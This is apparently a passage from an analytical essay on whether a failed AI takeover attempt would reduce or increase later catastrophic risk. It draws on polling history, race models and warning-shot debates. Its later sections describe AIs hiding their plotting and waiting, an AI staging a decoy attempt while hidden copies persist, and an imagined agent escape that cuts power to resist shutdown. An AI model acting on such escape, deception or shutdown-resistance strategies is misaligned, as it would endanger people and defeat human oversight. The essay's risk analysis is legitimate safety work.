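Public anger can also fade before it changes the law. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, support for stricter US gun laws rose from 43% to 58% in Gallup's polls, then fell to 49% within a year. The Senate rejected wider background checks in April 2013, while support was still fairly high. Gun owners were well organised and cared about the issue constantly, while many supporters of stricter laws cared mainly after a shooting. AI companies have a similar advantage, although with fewer devoted supporters.

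Some people might attack data centres or the people who work for AI companies. In spring 2020, arsonists in Britain burned dozens of mobile phone masts because of a false rumour that 5G signals caused or spread COVID-19. After a real AI attack, people would have better grounds for anger. The attacks of April 2026 suggest that homes would be easier targets than guarded data centres. Violence could also discredit peaceful campaigners, or destroy computers that hospitals need during the recovery.

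Governments might take **emergency powers** instead. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some of its powers were due to expire in 2005, but Congress kept renewing several of them until 2020. Two thirds of Americans disapprove of President Trump's handling of AI, but distrust before a disaster is a poor guide to how much power people will accept after it. President George W. Bush's approval rating in Gallup's polls jumped from 51% to 90% after the 2001 attacks. Emergency powers could help officials shut down a rogue AI quickly, but they would not necessarily make developers build safer AI.

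People might also respond by wanting more AI. After Sandy Hook, Americans bought about 3 million more guns than they otherwise would have, according to *Firearms and accidental deaths* (Levine and McKnight, 2017). Some wanted protection and others feared a ban. Companies and governments could likewise rush to buy AI defences, just as Hugging Face's staff used AI to investigate the break-in. This response is most likely if people blame whoever was using the AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. If a foreign government seemed to be behind an attack, many Americans might see slowing AI development as surrender.

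## Whether a failed attempt lowers or raises the risk of a later catastrophe

A failed takeover attempt makes a later catastrophe less likely if people respond with lasting limits, and more likely if they hurry to build stronger AI. It also changes what people believe about the danger, which is easy to confuse with a change in the danger itself.

### What an attempt reveals and what it changes

A failed attempt lowers the risk of a later catastrophe if that risk ends up lower than it would have been in the same world, with the same AIs, had no attempt happened. Suppose officials put the chance of a later AI catastrophe at 5%. After an attempt fails, the investigation convinces them that the chance had been 20% all along, and they bring in rules that cut it to 12%. Their estimate has more than doubled, but the attempt has made people safer, because without it the chance would have stayed at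 20%.

Forecasts often mix up how much an incident reveals about the danger with how much the response to it reduces the danger. In a study by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and colleagues, people sceptical of AI risk put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 0.1%. They would raise it to 1% if evaluators found an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but only to 0.25% if AI incidents killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. We can't tell from these figures alone whether mass deaths would hardly persuade them, or whether they would be persuaded but expected the deaths to provoke a response that removed most of the danger.

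### Proof that persuades doubters

After an incident, campaigners can ask a government to respond to a failure that has already happened, which governments find much easier than acting on a forecast. *Preparing for a warning shot* makes this argument and suggests that pauses and compulsory oversight may become politically possible only after a concrete incident. Carlsmith likewise thinks that a frightening enough failure could lead to product recalls, international agreements and even bans that nobody would consider in calmer times.

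The writer Gwern Branwen doubts that such proof would persuade many people. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, Branwen calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The same clumsy attempt can look like a warning to one person and like a minor bug that the company soon patched to another. In 2023, a Microsoft chatbot that called itself Sydney threatened some users, and many people found this funny and made memes about it because Sydney obviously could not carry out its threats. Because people judge such events differently, a promise to worry after a warning shot doesn't specify what evidence would be enough.

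Branwen's argument is about events in which nobody gets hurt, so it is strongest for an attempt that a company stops early. Nobody would make affectionate memes about an AI that had killed hundreds of people, but they might still disagree about whether it had wanted power or had malfunctioned. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that several warnings have already been wasted because even experts disagreed about what they were seeing. On this view, an event mostly influences people who have worked out in advance what it would mean.

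Governments and developers could agree now on what would count as evidence of a takeover attempt. For example, they could treat an AI as having attempted to escape if its logs show it copying its weights to an outside server after learning that staff planned to retire it. This would not convince everybody, but it would make it harder for a company to redefine the event afterwards.

### Time to respond

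Carlsmith prefers early warning shots to late ones, because weaker AIs are easier to stop and researchers have more time to learn from what happened. An AI that attempts a takeover early because it expects its developer to replace it could give people that extra time.

People might not respond to a failed attempt by reducing the risk of a later catastrophe. Carlsmith compares AI with climate change, where scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and broadly agreed on the problem in the 1980s, but emissions continued. The comparison is imperfect, since an AI attack could kill people immediately and leave less doubt about who was responsible.

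Governments must also be able to act on the warning. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, examines how they could lose that ability. Powerful chips could spread to too many owners, better algorithms could reduce the number of chips a developer needs, or someone could release a catastrophically dangerous model. People may not recognise the point of no return when they pass it. Barnett recommends that governments take fairly cheap steps now to keep the option of restraint. They have good reason not to wait for a failed attempt, because even excellent proof of the danger could come after they have lost the ability to act.

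### Cooperation and stronger defences

In the RAND exercises about a worldwide cyberattack that killed 26 people in Los Angeles, Smith and colleagues found that the response depended heavily on whom the players blamed. Players who blamed China regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for further moves around Taiwan. Players who blamed a rogue AI wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks, which would be hard to do while also preparing for a conflict with it.

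This is some evidence that a shared threat can bring rivals together, but all the players were advising the American side, and nobody played a Chinese government deciding whether to believe the Americans. A real Chinese government might suspect that the Americans had invented the rogue AI to hide their own attack.

The players also looked for measures that would be useful regardless of who had attacked. They wanted to protect military communications and essential services, isolate suspect data centres, and plan how to disable dangerous robots. After a failed attempt, governments might finally pay for these measures, and the next AI to attempt a takeover would then face better defences.

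An AI that studied the first attempt could avoid the defences built in response. This is a serious problem for narrow fixes, such as blocking the one route the first AI used, but less so for manual switches in power stations or offline backups, which would protect against many kinds of attack.

### Whether a disaster slows a race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a disaster would not slow an AI race by itself. In Tan's model, two countries each decide whether to deploy a powerful AI before the other. The prize is worth V, building the AI costs I, and the chance that it is safe is π. If it is unsafe, the catastrophe costs each country D. When the winner takes the whole prize, a country's options are worth:

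deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines because a catastrophe hurts both countries whoever causes it. The loss cancels out when a country compares the two options, so the country does better by deploying first whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is.

Suppose I is 10, π is 0.8 and D is 100. Each country will race for any prize above 12.5, but deploying is worth more than having no AI at all only if the prize is above 37.5, which is (10 + 0.2 × 100)/0.8. Tan calls the range between those figures the "suicide region", where countries race even though they expect to end up worse off than with no AI.

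If a failed attempt convinces both countries that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 200, the upper figure rises to 62.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5. The countries race just as before, but the range in which racing is a mistake has doubled.

The result is worse if each country trusts its own AI more than its rival's. If a country thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75% chance, it will race for any prize above 6.25 when D is 100. When D is 200, it will race for any prize, however small, because it thinks letting the rival go first is too dangerous.

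Tan's warning shot changes only what people believe about D. A failed takeover attempt would probably also make them think the next AI was less likely to be safe, which does matter in Tan's formula. If both countries lower that probability, π, from 0.8 to 0.4, they race only for prizes above 25, twice the earlier figure. The higher threshold may not help much if the prize is world dominance, but a disaster would have some effect on the race.

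Tan also assumes that if one country holds back, the other goes ahead. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) instead lets both countries choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Countries that think the danger outweighs the advantage of winning may still race, but cooperation between them becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that adding risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

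*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the AI race between governments as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would rather hold back if it could be sure that the other would too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If this is right, a failed takeover attempt could lower the risk of a later catastrophe by convincing both governments that winning the race might also destroy them. Each would still need some way to check that the other was holding back.

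The models differ mainly in whether the race has already begun. Tan's model starts when a rival is already speeding up, which fits December 2026 better, since the United States and China have not agreed to slow down. Tan thinks a disaster could still help by leading governments to change the payoffs, for example by requiring a developer to put up a large deposit, which it would lose if it deployed an AI without an independent safety certificate.

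Countries could also share the prize. With the original figures, a promise of 40% to the loser would raise the point at which they race from 12.5 to 62.5, the level at which deployment is worthwhile for the two countries together. But it is hard to see who would enforce the promise, since a country that had just gained overwhelming power would have little reason to keep it.

### Patching the fault and learning the wrong lesson

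After a failed attempt, AI companies might appear to have fixed the problem without understanding it. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI companies with NASA. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in January 1967, engineers identified the probable cause, damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line. Six of the next seven missions that set out to land on the moon succeeded. AI companies mostly retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, because they cannot trace it to a faulty part.

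Carlsmith gives an example of how this goes wrong. If developers penalise an AI for lying, it may learn not to tell lies that they would catch. It would then behave better in tests but still have the same reasons to lie.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI and Anthropic did better than this by linking the behaviour to flaws in training. They still had less assurance than NASA, because nobody can inspect a retrained model and confirm that the fault is gone.

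Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. In their view, an AI capable of defeating humanity would not make a clumsy attempt, so any failed attempt would come from a much weaker system. Its developer could argue that the AI failed because it was too stupid, and that the solution is a smarter AI. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might ask to rush ahead with AI that defends against pandemics.

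The launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, is a precedent for a shock that made people speed up. After the Soviet Union launched it in October 1957, the United States greatly increased its spending on science and education, and the budget of its National Science Foundation roughly tripled by 1959. Americans had taken Sputnik as proof that they were falling behind, and they might react the same way to an attack that used a Chinese model.

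Stronger defences do not always require stronger AI. A government could give existing models to hospitals and power companies to find flaws in their software, and still delay the next generation. But AI companies would have a financial interest in saying that only the next generation was good enough, and frightened officials might have nobody independent to ask.

### What COVID-19 says about AI

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Soares argued that governments would not restrain AI, because they had not banned gain-of-function research even after a pandemic that killed millions. Only a small group of researchers wanted that research and much of its funding was public, whereas AI has a huge industry behind it.

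The 2026 US ban on federal funding weakens Soares's argument but doesn't refute it, because the ban came more than six years after the pandemic began and covers only one country's grants. A similarly slow response to a failed AI takeover attempt would probably be useless.

Commenters replied that COVID-19 is only one example. Governments acted strongly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Without waiting for a catastrophe, they also repaired old software before the year 2000, set up systems to track asteroids, and helped secure the former Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. These examples show that governments can act sensibly, but none of them required a country to give up a technology that was making its companies rich.

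Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence, even if the AI that caused it was far from superintelligent. They also note that American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the 2001 attacks to do it, though Iraq had largely no connection to the attacks. A disaster can therefore help whichever group has a plan ready, including a group that wants to speed up AI development.

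### Weakened institutions and overconfident survivors

A very destructive attempt could leave a government too busy caring for the injured and maintaining the power supply to regulate AI. Carlsmith adds that an AI that had behaved well for years might attempt a takeover once other AIs had caused enough disruption to improve its odds. The first attempt would then make a second more likely to succeed, even if the two AIs were unconnected.

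The same damage might also slow AI development. A long blackout would stop data centres as well as hospitals, and investors might refuse to fund new data centres. A pandemic would leave AI chips intact, so it could weaken governments much more than it slowed AI companies. How much the risk rises therefore depends on the kind of damage as well as the amount.

People may become overconfident after a less destructive attempt. Branwen notes that some people treat the near misses of the Cold War as proof that nuclear war was never likely. Engineers call a related habit the normalisation of deviance, in which staff gradually stop taking a warning sign seriously because nothing bad has followed it.

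Surviving an attack is weak evidence of good defences, and it would be dangerous for officials to treat it as proof. Suppose a country's defences are equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attack has a 5% chance of succeeding against strong defences and a 50% chance against weak ones. After one failed attack, the chance that the defences are strong rises only from 50% to about 66% (0.95 ÷ 1.45).

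Survivors do not always become complacent. American electricity companies, for example, responded to Three Mile Island by setting up their own inspection body.

### AIs that learn to wait

A failed attempt could lead later AIs to wait longer before acting. They might read about the failure in their training data, and developers would retire the models they caught plotting but keep the ones that hid their plotting. Carlsmith expects fewer warnings as AIs become better at predicting what people will detect, whether or not the AIs have become safer. A few years without incidents could then convince people that they had solved the problem.

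An AI that waits to attempt a takeover risks being replaced by its developer first. More patient AIs could therefore be slightly less dangerous if companies kept replacing them. But people would see far fewer failed attempts, and if each new model also waited, one might eventually stay in use long enough to get its chance.

### An attempt staged to mislead

A capable AI could also fail on purpose. It would know that people would study the attempt, and could plan it around the conclusions they were likely to draw.

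Such an AI might want people to trust a useless safety measure. For example, it could attack whenever its developer left out a certain instruction and behave perfectly whenever the developer included it. The developer might then rely on that instruction to control a much more powerful model. Alternatively, the AI could hide copies of itself on other companies' servers and then stage an obvious attempt on its developer's servers. Governments might respond by stopping every large training run, which would hold back competing AIs while the hidden copies prepared the real attack.

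A staged attempt would be very risky for the AI. People might shut down all related models, search every data centre and find the hidden copies. To judge whether the plan was worth trying, the AI would have to predict how companies and several governments would react, and METR found agents weak at this kind of strategic judgement in early 2026. A staged attempt therefore seems unlikely from current systems, though less so from later ones.

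Because an AI might fail on purpose, people responding to any attempt should distrust a fix that works surprisingly well and test it on models that have had no exposure to the incident. They should also keep looking for hidden copies after the obvious attack is over. These precautions are worth taking even if the AI failed by accident.

### Testing one imagined attack

Researchers who want to halt work on superintelligence have proposed eight tests for whether a warning shot would lead to effective action. The first is whether the event is likely to happen. The others concern its timing, its effect on people, and whether a workable response is ready.

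Suppose a group of AI agents escapes from an American company one February. They copy themselves to rented servers in several countries, then cut off power to ten million people for three days to stop staff from shutting them down. About 400 people die, mostly from cold and failed medical equipment. The company recovers logs in which the agents discuss how to gain lasting control, and engineers delete all the known copies.

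| Test | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen | Uncertain: a long blackout takes more stealth than agents had in early 2026 |
| Timely | Governments can still prevent something worse | Uncertain: unknown copies may remain abroad |
| Visceral | People feel the harm | Pass |
| Sudden | It happens fast enough to be a shared moment | Pass |
| Unexpected | It changes what people thought possible | Uncertain: the Hugging Face break-in may have prepared them |
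| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it | Pass, if they trust the logs |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Uncertain: some will want AI defences |
| Response available | Advocates have a credible policy ready | Uncertain: draft rules exist, but no agreement with China |

How much a failed attempt disrupts daily life probably matters more here than how much technical skill it shows. In 2021, hackers attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down and drivers queued for petrol. Americans noticed this attack far more than the more skilful ones on Ukraine's power grid.

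If the agents had released a virus instead, people might never agree that an AI had made it, and many would want AI to help find a vaccine. The attack would then probably fail the tests for attribution and backlash, even if it killed a thousand times as many people.

The tests are too strict in one respect, because people can support useful limits on AI development without turning against it in general. Most Americans already favour independent safety standards, which a government could impose while companies kept building AI. Failing the backlash test would make a long halt unlikely, but not necessarily narrower limits.

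Once the attack has happened, its likelihood no longer matters, but four uncertain tests remain. If each has a 70% chance of a good result, and the results are independent, all four go well only 24% of the time. If each has an 80% chance, the figure is 41%. In practice the results would not be independent, since a frightened public would also make politicians more willing to adopt a policy. But even an attack as clear as this one could easily fail to lead to restraint.

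### How likely restraint has to be

A simple model shows how high that chance has to be. Let s be the chance that restraint follows the attempt. With restraint, the later risk becomes a times what it would have been without any attempt, where a is less than 1. Without restraint, it becomes b times as large, where b is more than 1 because of the damage, overconfidence and racing described above. On average, the attempt lowers the risk if

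s × a + (1 − s) × b < 1,

which is the same as

s > (b − 1) / (b − a).

Suppose a failed attempt raises the risk of a later catastrophe by 30% if nobody acts (b = 1.3) and lowers it by 60% if restraint follows (a = 0.4). The attempt then lowers the expected risk if the probability of restraint is above 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or one third.

But a 60% cut is optimistic if restraint is brief. Suppose ten dangerous years lie ahead, and restraint removes 80% of the risk in only two of them. It then removes about 16% of the total risk (0.8 × 2 ÷ 10), so a is about 0.84 and the threshold rises to about 65%. Two years is a little longer than China's pause on approving new reactors after Fukushima, and far longer than the AI companies' pauses in 2026.

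| Type of restraint | a | Threshold if b = 1.1 | Threshold if b = 1.3 | Threshold if b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts total risk by 60% | 0.40 | 14% | 33% | 45% |
| Cuts risk by 20% in all ten years | 0.80 | 33% | 60% | 71% |
| Cuts risk by 80% in two years | 0.84 | 38% | 65% | 76% |

All these inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured a or b. The calculation of a also adds the yearly risks, which is accurate only when they are small. At a risk of 2% a year, the exact value of a for the two-year case is about 0.85. At 10% a year it is about 0.90, which raises the threshold from 65% to 75%.

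Modest restraint can reduce risk more than drastic restraint if it lasts longer. Inspections that removed a fifth of each year's risk for ten dangerous years would do slightly more good than a halt that removed four fifths of it for two. Even this comparison favors the halt, because it assumes that the halt uses up two of the ten dangerous years. If the halt only postponed all ten, and nobody used the time to make AI safer, it would achieve nothing and a would be 1.

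The threshold is much lower for an attempt that does little damage. If a company stops an AI that is copying its own weights, no government is weakened and few people panic, so b might be only 1.05. Even the brief halt in the example would then need just a 24% chance of happening. But such an attempt is also less likely to lead to restraint, because Branwen's doubters can dismiss it. Outsiders would have to see the evidence, which the developer might prefer to keep private.

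After a destructive attempt, the change in risk depends heavily on whether governments have prepared limits that can last for years. Without such limits, the risk would be more likely to rise than fall, since a few weeks' pause by the companies would leave *a* very close to 1.

Even if a failed attempt would lower the risk of a later catastrophe, an attempt is not something to hope for, because it might succeed. Suppose the risk of a later catastrophe is 20%, and a failed attempt would cut it to 18%. If an attempt has a 5% chance of success, the total risk once it begins is 22.1% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.18). The attempt would make people safer on average only if its chance of success were below about 2.4%.
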